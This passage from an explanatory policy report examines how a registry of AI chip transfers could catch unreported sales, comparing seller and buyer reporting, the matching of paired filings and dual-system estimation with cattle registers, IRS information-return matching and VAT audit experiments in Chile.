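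Another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would make the latest holder in the chain responsible for a diverted chip, so that each company has a strong reason to watch for diversion. It suggests that random audits would probably be enough, because training a frontier model takes many chips. Such audits would probably detect a large diversion but could easily miss a small one. If 10 of the cloud company's 100 servers were missing, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of noticing that at least one was gone. If only one were missing, the chance would be 20 percent.

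But an inspector working from the registry can check only the sites listed in it, and so will miss a buyer who never files. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes routine audits and surprise inspections of sites that house high-risk chips, which also require knowing where those sites are.

### What a buyer might get for registering

Car buyers register partly because they benefit from it. Registration lets them drive the car legally, and in places like California the same process gets them the title, the document that proves ownership. Without the title, they would struggle to sell the car.

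AI chips have no such document, but registration could be tied to other things that buyers want, such as the warranty. If the designer replaced failed chips only for the recorded holder, the cloud company would have a good reason to register its new servers. The second-hand dealer's customers would have less reason, because the warranty might have run out before they bought the chips. Technical support and software updates could last longer than the warranty, and the designer could ask for a serial number before providing either. In both cases, the authority would need the designer's cooperation.

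The right to resell is the closest equivalent to a car's title. Suppose the law barred dealers from buying chips from anyone but the recorded holder. If the cloud company had never registered its servers, a dealer would find them under the distributor's name and refuse to buy them until the company corrected the record. That correction might come years late, but an honest company that expected to sell its servers one day would probably register them at the start.

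Buyers that want more chips, such as cloud companies that plan to expand every year, also have a lot to lose from a ban on future shipments. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists such a ban among the penalties for holding chips without authorisation. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned data centres already serving Chinese companies that they could face future export restrictions if they continued without a licence.

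None of these benefits matters much to a smuggler. A company that takes chips to China has probably given up on the warranty, and it can resell the chips to people who don't check registries. Still, if nearly every lawful holder registered, an unregistered chip would be suspicious wherever an inspector found it.

### More filers, and one who will stay silent

A duty on buyers applies to more companies than a duty on sellers, sixteen rather than five in the example, because the dealer has a dozen customers. The law could require the dealer to give each customer a notice of the rule, but the dealer couldn't make them file a report.

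The more serious problem is the last buyer in a smuggling chain. A Chinese company that receives banned chips won't report them to BIS, and American officials can't easily inspect its premises.

Buyer-only reporting could also lose information that a seller would have provided. In the case of the 2,400 H100s, the distributor would have had no duty to name the Malaysian shell company. BIS would have learned of the sale only if the shell company had filed, which it might have done to look respectable. Otherwise, the registry would still have listed the chips under the seller's name.

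That would give the seller a reason to make sure the buyer registers. A careful distributor might refuse to ship until the cloud company agreed to register, much as people who sell a car want it out of their name.

### The American law that Congress repealed before it began

Section 9006 of the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in 2010, would have made almost every American business report what it bought. Its purpose was to collect more tax from sellers who hid their income.

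Pettit and Liu (2011) explain how section 9006 would have worked in *1099 Information Reporting Requirements and Penalties as Modified in 2010*. A business that paid someone $600 or more in a year for services already had to file an information return, a form on which someone other than the taxpayer reports a payment to the tax authority. One copy went to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and another to the person paid. Purchases of goods and most payments to corporations were exempt. Section 9006 would have ended both exemptions for payments made from 2012 onwards.

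The $600 threshold applied to a buyer's total purchases from each seller over a year. A hairdresser who spent $60 a month at one wholesaler would have reached $720 and had to file. Congress had not raised the threshold since at least 1954, so inflation had steadily lowered its real value.

The National Taxpayer Advocate heads an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers. The Advocate's *Fiscal Year 2011 Objectives* (2010) puts the organisations affected at about 38 million, including 26 million sole proprietors outside farming, 2 million farms, 9 million companies and partnerships, 1 million charities and other tax-exempt bodies, and more than 100,000 government entities.

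Each of them would have had to get a tax number from every seller it paid $600 or more, sort its purchases by seller and send in the forms. If a seller refused to give a number, the buyer was supposed to hold back 28 percent of the price and pay it to the IRS, which is hard if the buyer has already paid in full at a till. The IRS estimated that one form took 16 minutes on average, so a business with 50 such suppliers would have spent about 13 hours a year on the forms. Payments by credit card were exempt because the card processors would report those anyway.

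The National Taxpayer Advocate also doubted that the IRS could make good use of the forms. Buyers would leave out sellers they had paid less than $600, while sellers had to declare all their sales. Buyers might also report goods they had later returned for a refund. The two sets of figures would then not match, even if everyone had been honest. Large shops would probably offer customers a yearly summary for their tax forms, which could draw business away from small shops that couldn't produce one.

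The IRS asked for comments on 1 July 2010. Within a week, scores of taxpayers and accountants had replied calling for repeal. The American Numismatic Association urged coin dealers and collectors to write to Congress, partly because collectors who handed over their tax numbers when selling coins might risk identity theft. The US Chamber of Commerce organised a letter from "more than 1,099" chambers, associations and businesses, a reference to Form 1099.

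Some supporters of the health-care law also objected to its reporting rule. John Arensmeyer, head of the advocacy group Small Business Majority, thought the law did a lot for small firms, but in *Small Business Relieved as President 86es 1099 Provision* (2011) he called the rule a "huge paperwork burden". The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2011) supported repealing the rule because the burden of reporting purchases of goods was "too great".

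Repeal meant giving up a lot of expected revenue. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation had estimated that section 9006 would raise $17.1 billion between 2012 and 2019. It estimated only $3.4 billion for a proposal that covered payments to corporations but not goods, so most of the revenue seems to have depended on covering goods, which was the unpopular part. *Estimated Revenue Effects of the Chairman's Amendment* (2011) put the cost of repeal at $21.9 billion over a longer period, through 2021.

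Congress repealed the whole provision, though it could have narrowed the duty instead. One Senate amendment would have raised the threshold for reporting goods to $5,000 and exempted certain businesses with 25 or fewer employees from reporting them. PolitiFact gives the votes for repeal as 314 to 112 in the House and 87 to 12 in the Senate. President Obama signed the repeal on 14 April 2011, more than eight months before the duty was due to start.

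Nobody filed a form under section 9006, so there is no way to know how many buyers would have complied or how much tax the forms would have raised. The episode is better evidence of how much paperwork businesses will accept. Congress didn't object to buyers reporting in principle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *1099 Information Reporting Requirements and Penalties* (2011), the repeal restored the rules to their earlier scope, so businesses still had to report what they paid for services.

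Low thresholds have also caused trouble since then. The IRS repeatedly delayed a $600 reporting threshold for payment platforms. Congress dropped it in 2025, at an estimated cost of $8.9 billion over ten years, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Victory for Taxpayers*.

### How buying chips is different

A rule for AI chips could avoid much of this. At the prices in the Malaysian case, an order of 100 H100s would cost $5 million. Even if the report took a clerk a whole day, the clerk's wages would be tiny compared with that. The buyer would also know at once that it had to report the purchase, because the rule would cover named products rather than any purchases that added up to $600 over a year.

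The coin collectors' worry about personal data matters less when most buyers are companies. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking only the types or volumes of chips that raise less concern about individuals' privacy.

The two cases become harder to tell apart when buyers are small. Used chips will probably get cheaper, and some will go to firms with no compliance staff. A reporting threshold of 100 chips would exempt the dealer's twelve customers, but their chips would drop out of the registry. Lowering the threshold to one chip would keep those chips in the registry, but the duty would then cover the buyers least likely to know about it.

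The comparison with tax overstates how honestly chip buyers would report. The IRS was targeting the seller, and a business that bought office furniture had no reason to hide the purchase. It would normally want to deduct the cost from its taxable profits. With smuggled chips, the buyer may have something to hide, so some buyers would not fill in even a short, easy form honestly.

### Statements that buyers already sign

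Export controls already require some buyers to state their plans in writing. Under the eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, the purchaser and the company that will finally receive the goods each sign a statement supporting the seller's application for an export licence. The signer must be an official who personally knows the facts and has the power to control how the goods are used, and the buyer can't delegate signing to an outside agent. If any information is unknown, BIS instructs the buyer to disclose that in the statement.

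The buyer has a strong reason to sign the statement, because without it the seller may not get the licence and the buyer may not get the goods. If the statement is false, investigators also have a named official to question.

The statement is a weak record of transfers, though. The buyer signs it before the goods leave, so it describes what the buyer intends to do with them and can't confirm that they arrived. One statement can support several licence applications for up to four years. If the buyer's plans change, it must promptly send a new statement to the licence applicant, usually the seller, but the section doesn't require the buyer to notify BIS.

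AI chips don't normally need this statement. The general requirement covers certain major military equipment going to countries other than China, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for a statement in other cases. China has its own end-user statement. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made certifications by the exporter a condition.

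The "Delivery Verification Certificate", used for goods imported into the United States, is closer to a real buyer's report. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS forms*, foreign suppliers may ask American importers for one because foreign governments want assurance that strategic goods sent to the United States have not been diverted. A chip rule could ask for both documents, one before the chips ship and one after they arrive. The cloud company would probably send the second if its next order depended on it, but a buyer that never meant to order again could ignore it.

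## How does matching two filings expose a missing one?

Suppose the law required both the Singaporean distributor and the Malaysian cloud company to report the sale of 100 servers. If the distributor filed and the cloud company didn't, officials would know which servers had supposedly changed hands, when, and which company to ask about the missing report. They would learn just as much if only the cloud company filed. Under a seller-only rule, if the distributor failed to file, officials would have no sign of the sale, at least until somebody resold the servers.

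Cattle registers are a better example of matching than chip rules, none of which currently produces two filings to match. Each animal has its own identity number and may be sold several times, and in some countries both the seller and the buyer have to report each sale.

Officials can also compare the two sides' records without making anyone file. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest following a random sample of exported chips through contracts, bills of lading and the receiving site's intake records. They think doing this for every chip would be infeasible because the trail runs through many companies in several countries. With matching, each company files a short standard record and a computer compares them all, so officials need the underlying documents only when a filing is missing or two filings disagree.

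### Pairing the filings

Officials first choose a matching key, the set of details that two filings must share to count as reports of the same transfer. The most useful detail is the chip's serial number, but the same chip may be transferred several times, so the key also needs the seller, the buyer and the date. Company names are hard to match because one clerk may write a name in full and another may abbreviate it. Sweden gives every farm holding a unique number, and a chip registry could do the same for companies.

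Each filing should also name the other party. The National Audit Office's *Identifying and Tracking Livestock in England* (2003) shows what happens otherwise. Farmers had to report cattle arriving or leaving, but not where the cattle had come from or were going. If one of the two farmers didn't report a movement, the animal's history had a gap, and officials couldn't tell from the other farmer's report whom to ask. By the end of 2002 the British register had 1.7 million of these unresolved "anomalies". Special teams reduced the number to 1.2 million by September 2003, about 3 percent of all movements reported by then.

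Officials have to wait until both parties' deadlines have passed before treating a filing as missing. Cattle keepers in England and Wales have three days to report a movement, according to the government guidance *Report and record cattle movements*. In 2003, keepers reported a fifth of movements late, so a computer that flagged missing reports on the fourth day would have flagged many that were already in the post.

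The computer begins by pairing filings that agree on every part of the key. Nöremark, Håkansson and colleagues (2009), in *Spatial and temporal investigations of reported movements, births and deaths of cattle*, did this with a year of Swedish reports of cattle sales and purchases. About 80 percent of the reports had a perfect match. The researchers then relaxed the key in stages, with these results:

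| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 414,246 | 80.3% |
| Match except for the date | 71,158 | 13.8% |
| Match except for one holding number | 7,216 | 1.4% |
| Holding number and date both differ, dates under a week apart | 2,918 | 0.6% |
| No match, but the animal was where the report put it | 14,434 | 2.8% |
| Excluded as duplicate, irrelevant, inconsistent or unexplained | 5,609 | 1.1% |

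Relaxing the matching key raised the share of reports with a partner from 80 to 96 percent. Most of the gain came from ignoring differences in the date, some of which may not have been errors, since an animal that leaves one farm in the evening can arrive at the next the following day. Servers sent by sea could take weeks, so a chip rule would have to specify whether to report the date of dispatch or delivery, or allow a wide gap between the dates in the two filings.

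Allowing a wide gap between the dates on two filings can also hide missing reports. Suppose the distributor sells a server to the cloud company on 1 March, takes it back as faulty on 3 March and sells it to the same company again on 6 March. If the distributor reports only the first sale and the cloud company reports only the second purchase, a computer that allows a week's difference will pair the two filings. Officials will see one properly reported sale and miss that each company failed to file once.

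Specialists in record linkage take standard precautions against matching errors. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) lists the usual stages: setting a threshold for how similar two records must be, having a clerk decide the doubtful cases, and forcing the records into one-to-one pairs. Without the one-to-one rule, a single purchase report could be used to confirm two sales.

After these passes, officials can sort the filings into matched pairs, conflicting filings and unpaired filings. Serial numbers make many conflicts easier to resolve. If the distributor reports 800 chips and the cloud company reports 720, officials can compare serial numbers to identify the 80 chips in dispute and treat the sale as matched for the other 720. From the totals alone, they would know only that somebody was wrong.

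The Swedish researchers threw out about 4,500 reports that were inconsistent or that they couldn't explain, such as an animal leaving the same farm twice without returning in between. That made sense because they wanted clean data for studying how disease spreads. An export-control agency would probably want to start with reports like these. A company that appears to sell the same chip twice without getting it back may have mistyped a number or copied a label.

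Copied labels are a concern. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro, who allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. Matching compares the numbers on two filings, but it doesn't show whether either party looked at the chips. If the cloud company copies its 800 numbers from the distributor's packing list without opening the crates, its filing confirms little more than that a delivery arrived.

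### Ten thousand transfers

Imagine that 10,000 transfers take place in a year. Sellers report 95 percent of them and buyers report 90 percent, and nobody makes a mistake on the form. Whether the buyer files has nothing to do with whether the seller does. The transfers then divide up like this:

| | Buyer files | Buyer doesn't file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller files | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
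| Seller doesn't file | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Officials receive 18,500 filings, which the computer sorts into 8,550 matched pairs, 950 unpaired filings from sellers and 450 unpaired filings from buyers. No filings conflict, because nobody made a mistake. The registry therefore has some record of 9,950 transfers. It has no record of the other 50, because neither party reported them.

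If filing rates stayed the same, the registry would record 9,500 transfers under a seller-only rule, and adding buyers' filings would bring in another 450. Under a buyer-only rule it would record 9,000, and adding sellers' filings would bring in another 950. How many transfers a second filing adds depends on how often the first party fails to file and how often the second party files.

Matching also helps officials check the transfers they already knew about. Under a seller-only rule, the 950 sales that buyers didn't report would look the same as the 8,550 that they did. With both sets of filings, officials can see that 950 of the sellers' reports have no matching report from a buyer. Some of those buyers will have forgotten to file, and some may be hiding their chips. In other cases, the seller may have invented a customer to explain where its chips went. An unmatched filing gives officials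 a reason to investigate, and they may have to question both companies to find out which one is at fault.

### Estimating what neither side reported

Officials have no filings for the 50 unseen transfers, but they can estimate how many there are. Of the 9,000 transfers that buyers reported, sellers also reported 8,550, or 95 percent. If buyers' reports are a fair sample of all transfers, sellers reported about 95 percent of all transfers. Sellers reported 9,500, so the total must be about 10,000.

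This reasoning gives the dual-system formula, where N is the estimated total:

N = (seller filings × buyer filings) / matched pairs = (9,500 × 9,000) / 8,550 = 10,000

Subtracting the 9,950 known transfers from the estimated total of 10,000 leaves 50 that neither side reported. Officials can also get this number by multiplying the count of unmatched seller filings by the count of unmatched buyer filings, then dividing by the number of matched pairs: 950 × 450 / 8,550 = 50.

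Biologists use the same formula to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked. In *Coverage Error Models for Census and Survey Data*, Wolter (1983) traces the method's modern development to work published in 1896 and credits Sekar and Deming's *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates* (1949) with first applying it to human births and deaths. For that use, the two lists come from separate attempts to record the same births or deaths, such as by a local registrar and a household survey. Census offices have since compared their counts with follow-up surveys to estimate how many people the census missed.

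The estimate is fairly precise when both lists are nearly complete. In the 10,000-transfer example, the standard error is about 8, using a formula from Račinskij (2020), *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*. So if chance were the only source of error, the estimate of unseen transfers would usually be within about 15 of the true number.

The estimate of what both sides missed becomes much less reliable when each side misses a lot. *Use of the Chandrasekar-Deming Technique in the Liberian Fertility Survey* (Rumford, 1970) describes a survey in which a local registrar visited each household every month, and an outside supervisor visited every six months without seeing the registrar's records. In one district, both recorded the same 196 migrations. The registrars alone recorded another 486 and the supervisors alone another 147, so the formula implied that both had missed 365.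 Rumford thought this might be true but that the figure "could hardly be published". Editors comparing the household lists did find 149 migrations that neither had reported.

Officials can estimate the total without requiring every buyer to file. Suppose that at the end of each quarter they announced a digit from 0 to 9, and buyers had to report only the chips whose serial numbers ended in that digit. In the example, assuming one chip per transfer, buyers would file about 900 reports over the year, and about 855 of them would match a seller's report. That again suggests that sellers report 95 percent of transfers. But the sample would reveal only about 45 of the 450 transfers that sellers hid or forgot and that full buyer reporting would reveal. An authority that wants to find particular missing chips needs filings on every chip.

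### When the estimate goes wrong

*Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from HRDAG, which uses such methods to study human rights abuses, gives four conditions for an estimate from two lists. Nothing may enter or leave the population while the lists are being made, the analyst must pair the records correctly, every case must be equally likely to appear on a list, and appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other. Wolter adds that neither list should contain events that never happened. An invented sale breaks that condition because the seller's filing has no match, even though the buyer had no transfer to report.

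Failed matches inflate the estimate. If the computer misses 100 of the 8,550 true pairs, it counts 100 extra unpaired filings on each side, and the formula gives about 10,118 transfers instead of the true 10,000. One remedy is to check the matches for a random sample of filings carefully by hand and correct the total for the errors found. In Račinskij's simulations, this removed nearly all of the bias but made the estimate more variable, with a standard error two to three times as large as with perfect matching.

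If the two reports are not independent, the estimate is usually too low instead, because a transfer that one party fails to report is more likely to go unreported by the other too. Two neighbouring farmers who swap calves over a fence may both forget to report it, while a sale through a large dealer may produce two prompt reports.

The same could easily happen with chips. Suppose half of the 10,000 transfers are between large companies, where sellers file 99 percent of the time and buyers 98 percent. The other half are between small firms, where sellers file 91 percent of the time and buyers 82 percent. The overall rates are still 95 and 90 percent, but both sides now fail to report about 82 transfers, nearly all of them between small firms. Applying the formula to all the transfers together gives an estimate of only 45.

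Applying the formula to large and small firms separately would fix the error in this example. Wolter says Sekar and Deming suggested dividing the population this way to reduce what they called "correlation bias". This works only if officials can identify the groups from the filings. If neither party filed for another 500 smuggling deals, officials would receive the same 18,500 filings and the formula would still give 10,000. The estimate of unseen transfers is therefore best read as a minimum. A third list, such as carriers' delivery records, would let statisticians relax some of the conditions, though smugglers might keep their deals off that list too.

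Even a perfect estimate would not give officials a serial number or a company to question, but it could help them decide where to send inspectors. If sellers in one country left far more buyers' filings unmatched than sellers elsewhere did, officials could visit that country's distributors first.

### What serial numbers show without a second filing

A registry with serial numbers can expose some missing reports even if only one party to each transfer files. Suppose only sellers must report, and the distributor doesn't report its sale to the cloud company. The distributor remains the last recorded holder. Later, the cloud company reports selling the servers to a second-hand dealer. It must have acquired them first, so at least one earlier transfer is missing from the registry.

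A buyer-only rule allows the same check. If the cloud company never registers its purchase, the dealer will later report buying the servers from a company that the registry doesn't list as their holder.

Britain's cattle register automatically compares reports of an animal's movements to find missing ones. *Inferred Movements*, a help page from the British Cattle Movement Service, describes an animal reported as leaving Holding A on 1 June and Holding B on 1 September. The animal must have reached Holding B in between, so the computer fills in an arrival there on 1 June and the service asks the farmer to confirm or correct it. Civil registrars have a similar check. IIVRS, an institute for civil registration, reports that matching infants' death records to their birth records has helped identify unregistered births.

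The continuity check works only if each item is identified individually. Swedish farmers reported pigs in groups, and only the receiving farm filed a report, so Nöremark and colleagues could neither match reports nor check where an individual animal had been. They assumed that some pig movements were missing or wrong but couldn't assess how many. Officials would have much the same problem with chip reports that lacked serial numbers.

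A gap in the record shows that at least one report is missing, but it may not show how many. The distributor might have sold the servers to a broker, who sold them to a second broker, who sold them to the cloud company. If nobody reported these three sales, the registry would show a single gap between the distributor and the cloud company. Unreported sales would leave no gap if the chips returned to their last recorded holder before the next report. If the cloud company sold ten servers and bought them back a year later, and nobody reported either sale, the registry would correctly show the company as their holder at the end but would miss that someone else held them for a year.

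The check may also come late, because nobody will notice the distributor's missing report until the cloud company sells its servers, which may be several years later. By then the distributor may have closed or lost the invoice. Regular inventories would shorten the wait. Avellar and Grunewald note that data centres with a special BIS authorisation, called Data Center Validated End Users, already have to keep inventory logs and report every half-year. If the cloud company had a similar duty and listed a chip that the registry still placed with the distributor, the gap would appear within about six months. Such an inventory would serve as a late filing by the buyer, though it may not identify the seller.

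The most serious limit is that the continuity check cannot find a chip's last sale if it goes unreported. The check finds a missing sale only if somebody later reports the chip again, just as the death-record check finds a missing birth record only if the infant died. If a Chinese company buys smuggled chips and runs them until they fail, no later report will expose the missing sale.

### Which missing reports need a second filing

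The 10,000 transfers give a rough idea of how much each check can find. Under a seller-only rule, 500 of them are missing from the registry. Suppose the new owners later resell the chips in 60 percent of those cases and report 95 percent of the resales. The continuity check would find about 285 of the missing transfers, some of them years later, and never find the other 215. If buyers had to file too, their reports would reveal 450 of the 500 as soon as the deadline passed. Later resales would eventually reveal about 30 of the remaining 50, leaving about 20.

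The real benefit would probably be smaller for smuggled chips, because a smuggler's customer is much less likely to file than an ordinary buyer. But the example shows that officials can find an unreported sale without a second filing if the new owner later reports selling the chip and they can wait for that report. They need the second filing if the chip won't appear in any later report, or will appear only after the evidence has gone, unless an inspector happens to find the chip first.

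Under a seller-only rule, a sale can go unnoticed if the distributor fails to report it and the buyer is an honest company that keeps the servers for the rest of their working lives. Only the buyer's filing would promptly show that the servers had moved. Under a buyer-only rule, a front company can go unnoticed if it never registers its servers, because only the distributor's filing would name it.

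A second filing can't expose a transfer that both parties conceal, or an unreported shipment between a company's own buildings. To catch those, somebody has to check whether the last recorded holder still has the chips. Besides inspections, Avellar and Grunewald propose sending end users short-notice requests to return particular chips. A company that had shipped those chips to China would have trouble complying.

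## What has matching achieved in tax collection?

For tax year 2018, the IRS received more than 3.5 billion information returns and checked more than 150 million individual tax returns against them, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

An employer reports a worker's wages to the IRS, and a bank reports the interest it has paid the worker. The worker's own tax return should include both amounts. The worker gets copies of both reports, and so knows which amounts the IRS already has.

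### From mismatch to tax bill

The IRS compares these filings in its Automated Underreporter programme. Guttman and Shropshire describe three computer matches a year, one for tax returns filed by 15 April, one for people with an extension and one for late filers. The IRS ignores differences that would change the tax by less than a secret threshold, so it would probably never contact someone who left out $100 of interest.

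IRS employees then review some of the remaining mismatches. Under an old edition of the IRS manual, they should avoid "auditing" the return and needn't verify everything a taxpayer says. They only have to find out whether the mismatch has a good explanation. If it doesn't seem to have one, the IRS usually sends a notice called a CP 2000, which proposes a change to the tax. The taxpayer can agree or send an explanation. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, or the IRS doesn't accept the explanation, it sends a formal notice that allows time to go to court, and then assesses the extra tax.

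Counts for each of these steps are hard to find for recent years, but TRAC's *IRS Computerized Document Matching Program* gives them for the 1990s. TRAC is a research group at Syracuse University that collects government records.

| Stage | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with a possible discrepancy | 12,237,481 | 11,873,979 |
| Returns that an employee reviewed | 1,625,714 | 3,112,509 |
| Cases closed without contacting the taxpayer | 713,095 | 918,670 |
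| Taxpayers asked to explain | 912,619 | 2,193,839 |
| Adjustments for underreported income | 659,153 | 1,760,017 |

In 1997, IRS employees reviewed about a quarter of the mismatches and closed 30 percent of those without writing to anyone. Of the taxpayers they contacted, 80 percent had an adjustment. Overall, 57 percent of the reviewed mismatches led to an adjustment. The share was lower in 1995, at 41 percent, even though the IRS reviewed only about half as many returns that year and might have been expected to pick the best cases.

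Some mismatches arise because taxpayers put their income on the wrong line of the tax return. GAO (1991) recommended that the computer search as many lines as possible before flagging income as missing, and the IRS made changes of this kind. GAO also warned that a looser search could screen out cases worth pursuing. Researchers who matched Swedish cattle reports similarly relaxed their matching key.

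### How many mismatches the IRS follows up

The IRS's matching programme routinely found discrepancies in more than 20 million individual returns a year, according to a 2015 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. The extra tax assessed rose from $4.24 billion in fiscal year 2006 to $7.84 billion in 2013.

In fiscal year 2022 the IRS closed 1,582,131 of these cases and assessed $8.7 billion, according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*. By fiscal year 2025 the figures had fallen to 987,460 cases and $5.9 billion, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, part of its annual Data Book. One possible reason is a lack of staff. GAO found that by May 2025 the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue officers to workforce cuts, though those cuts can't explain any fall in earlier years.

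If the computer still finds about 20 million mismatches a year, the IRS now closes roughly one case for every 20 mismatches. Each closed case brings in about $6,000 in extra tax on average.

The IRS also uses information returns to find people who haven't filed a tax return. They are the closest tax equivalent to a chip buyer that never registers its purchase. The employer's form gives the IRS the person's name and income, and the IRS can prepare a substitute return and assess the tax itself. According to Guttman and Shropshire, in 2015 it worked over 600,000 of these cases and assessed $2.7 billion using only 93 staff years, or about 6,500 cases per staff year. In fiscal year 2025 it closed 592,773 cases, for nearly $2.9 billion.

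These cases cost the IRS little because it can calculate a bill without the missing taxpayer's help. An export-control agency that found an unpaired filing would know which chips were involved but would still have to find them.

### Unworked cases and wrong notices

The IRS can ignore many mismatches if it pursues the right ones, but it hasn't always done so. TIGTA (2017) examined a separate programme that checks employers' wage reports. For tax year 2013, the IRS worked 23,184 of the programme's 137,272 discrepancy cases, or 17 percent. The other 114,088 involved more than $7 billion of potentially underreported tax.

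TIGTA then found that the 23,184 largest unworked cases accounted for more than $6.8 billion of that total. The IRS could therefore have covered nearly all of the money without working more cases. These were potential amounts, and some employers might have had a good explanation. Still, the result suggests that a chip authority with few staff should rank its mismatches by the number and power of the chips.

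New reporting duties can also produce mismatches faster than an agency can handle them. In a review of nine companies that pay gig workers, TIGTA found 264,346 cases of potentially underreported payments for tax years 2012 to 2015. The number of discrepancies more than tripled over those years, and the IRS never pursued many of the cases.

Some of the notices are wrong. *Most Automated Underreporter Program Notices Are Correct; However, Additional Oversight Is Needed*, a 2008 audit, checked the notices that one IRS division sent to a random sample of 138 taxpayers. Seven of them, or 5.1 percent, contained inaccurate information. Because the sample was small, the true rate could have been between about 2 and 10 percent. The division closed about 1.3 million cases that year after sending notices, so at the sample's error rate, around 66,000 people would have received an inaccurate notice. Employees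 had looked at these cases before the notices went out, so human review doesn't remove every error.

### How honestly people report their income

Extra tax from notices is only part of what matching achieves. If people expect the IRS to compare their return with someone else's form, they may report honestly in the first place, and then there is no mismatch to count. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives misreporting rates for different kinds of income:

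| Type of income | Share misreported | Projected tax lost in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial information reporting, and tax withheld by the payer (wages) | 1% | $9 billion |
| Substantial information reporting only (such as pensions and interest) | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or no information reporting (such as income from a sole trader's business) | 55% | $179 billion |

The misreporting rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. To project the 2022 amounts, the IRS assumed that people's behaviour hadn't changed since then (*Tax Gap Projections Methodology*, 2024). No newer figures have replaced them. Barry Johnson, who was the IRS's chief data officer when it made the projections, wrote that the update due in autumn 2025 was still delayed (*Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

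The 1 percent figure is a poor guide to what matching could do for chips, because employers also withhold tax from wages and a chip registry has nothing like withholding. The difference between 6 and 55 percent is a fairer comparison, since the payer doesn't withhold tax in either case. But the two figures cover different kinds of income. A pensioner copies a number from a form, while a plumber has to add up a year's jobs and subtract the cost of pipes and petrol, and would still make some errors even if every customer filed a form.

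In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues found an even wider gap in a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, reports that people in the audits had evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, compared with 37 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so people evaded tax on roughly 2 percent overall. NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, gives the study's conclusion that rich countries have little tax evasion mainly because cheating is difficult there, and less because people are reluctant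 to cheat.

The researchers randomly chose whom to audit and whom to threaten with an audit, but not whose income a bank or employer would report, so the comparison between the two kinds of income wasn't randomised. Still, the Danish and American figures show a gap in the same direction, and it is so large that differences between the people who earn each kind of income are unlikely to explain all of it.

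### How a buyer's deduction keeps a seller honest

Employers and banks are useful informants because they have little reason to hide what they pay. Under value-added tax (VAT), the seller and the buyer each have a reason to misreport, but in opposite directions.

Suppose a server maker sells a distributor $5 million of servers in a country with a 19 percent VAT, Chile's rate at the time of the research below. The maker charges the distributor $950,000 in VAT and owes that money to the tax authority, less the VAT it paid on its own purchases. The distributor can deduct the $950,000 from its own VAT bill if it has a receipt.

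The server maker would owe less tax if it recorded the $5 million sale as $3 million. But the distributor wants to deduct the tax on the full $5 million, so their records would not match. If the distributor also recorded $3 million, it would lose $380,000 of its deduction.

This protection disappears at the end of the chain. A person buying a laptop at a shop can't deduct the VAT and has no reason to want a receipt, so the shop can leave the sale out of its books without anyone's help.

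Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested this with the Chilean tax authority. In the first of two experiments, the authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen small and medium-sized firms, telling them that they had been selected for analysis and could face an audit if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms got no letter.

A letter threatening an audit raised the median firm's declared VAT by 7.6 percent over the next four months. Other firms got a letter about the tax authority's website or one appealing to their civic duty, and neither had a significant effect on the median. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have caused the increase.

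Pomeranz then looked at where the extra declared sales came from, using firms that sold to both consumers and other firms. The letter made these firms 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

An audit is more likely to uncover a hidden sale to another firm than a hidden shop sale, because the buying firm has a record of it. If firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the letter should have had more effect on sales to other firms. Pomeranz infers that firms were already reporting those sales more honestly. The inference is indirect, and it would fail if firms had read the letter as a warning about their shop sales in particular. Pomeranz interviewed firms while testing the letters and found no sign of this.

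The second experiment tested the mechanism. The authority planned to audit 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion, and it warned a random half of them several months ahead. The warned firms' suppliers became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, compared with the suppliers of unwarned firms. The warned firms' customers showed no significant change. One would expect this pattern if firms facing an audit asked their suppliers for proper receipts, which the suppliers then had to enter in their own books. The authority audited only about 27 percent of the firms, partly because of a large earthquake, but the audited firms in the two groups were similar.

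Most Chilean firms never sent their purchase records to the tax authority. Instead, they kept handwritten books that an auditor could ask to see, so the deterrent was the possibility of a comparison. This is encouraging for Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to check the paperwork for a random sample of exported chips, since companies might keep honest records without filing every one. But the small rural firms had kept the same kinds of records before the warning, apparently without reporting honestly. Pomeranz thinks they had correctly judged that nobody was likely to check.

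### What firms in Ecuador did after a notice

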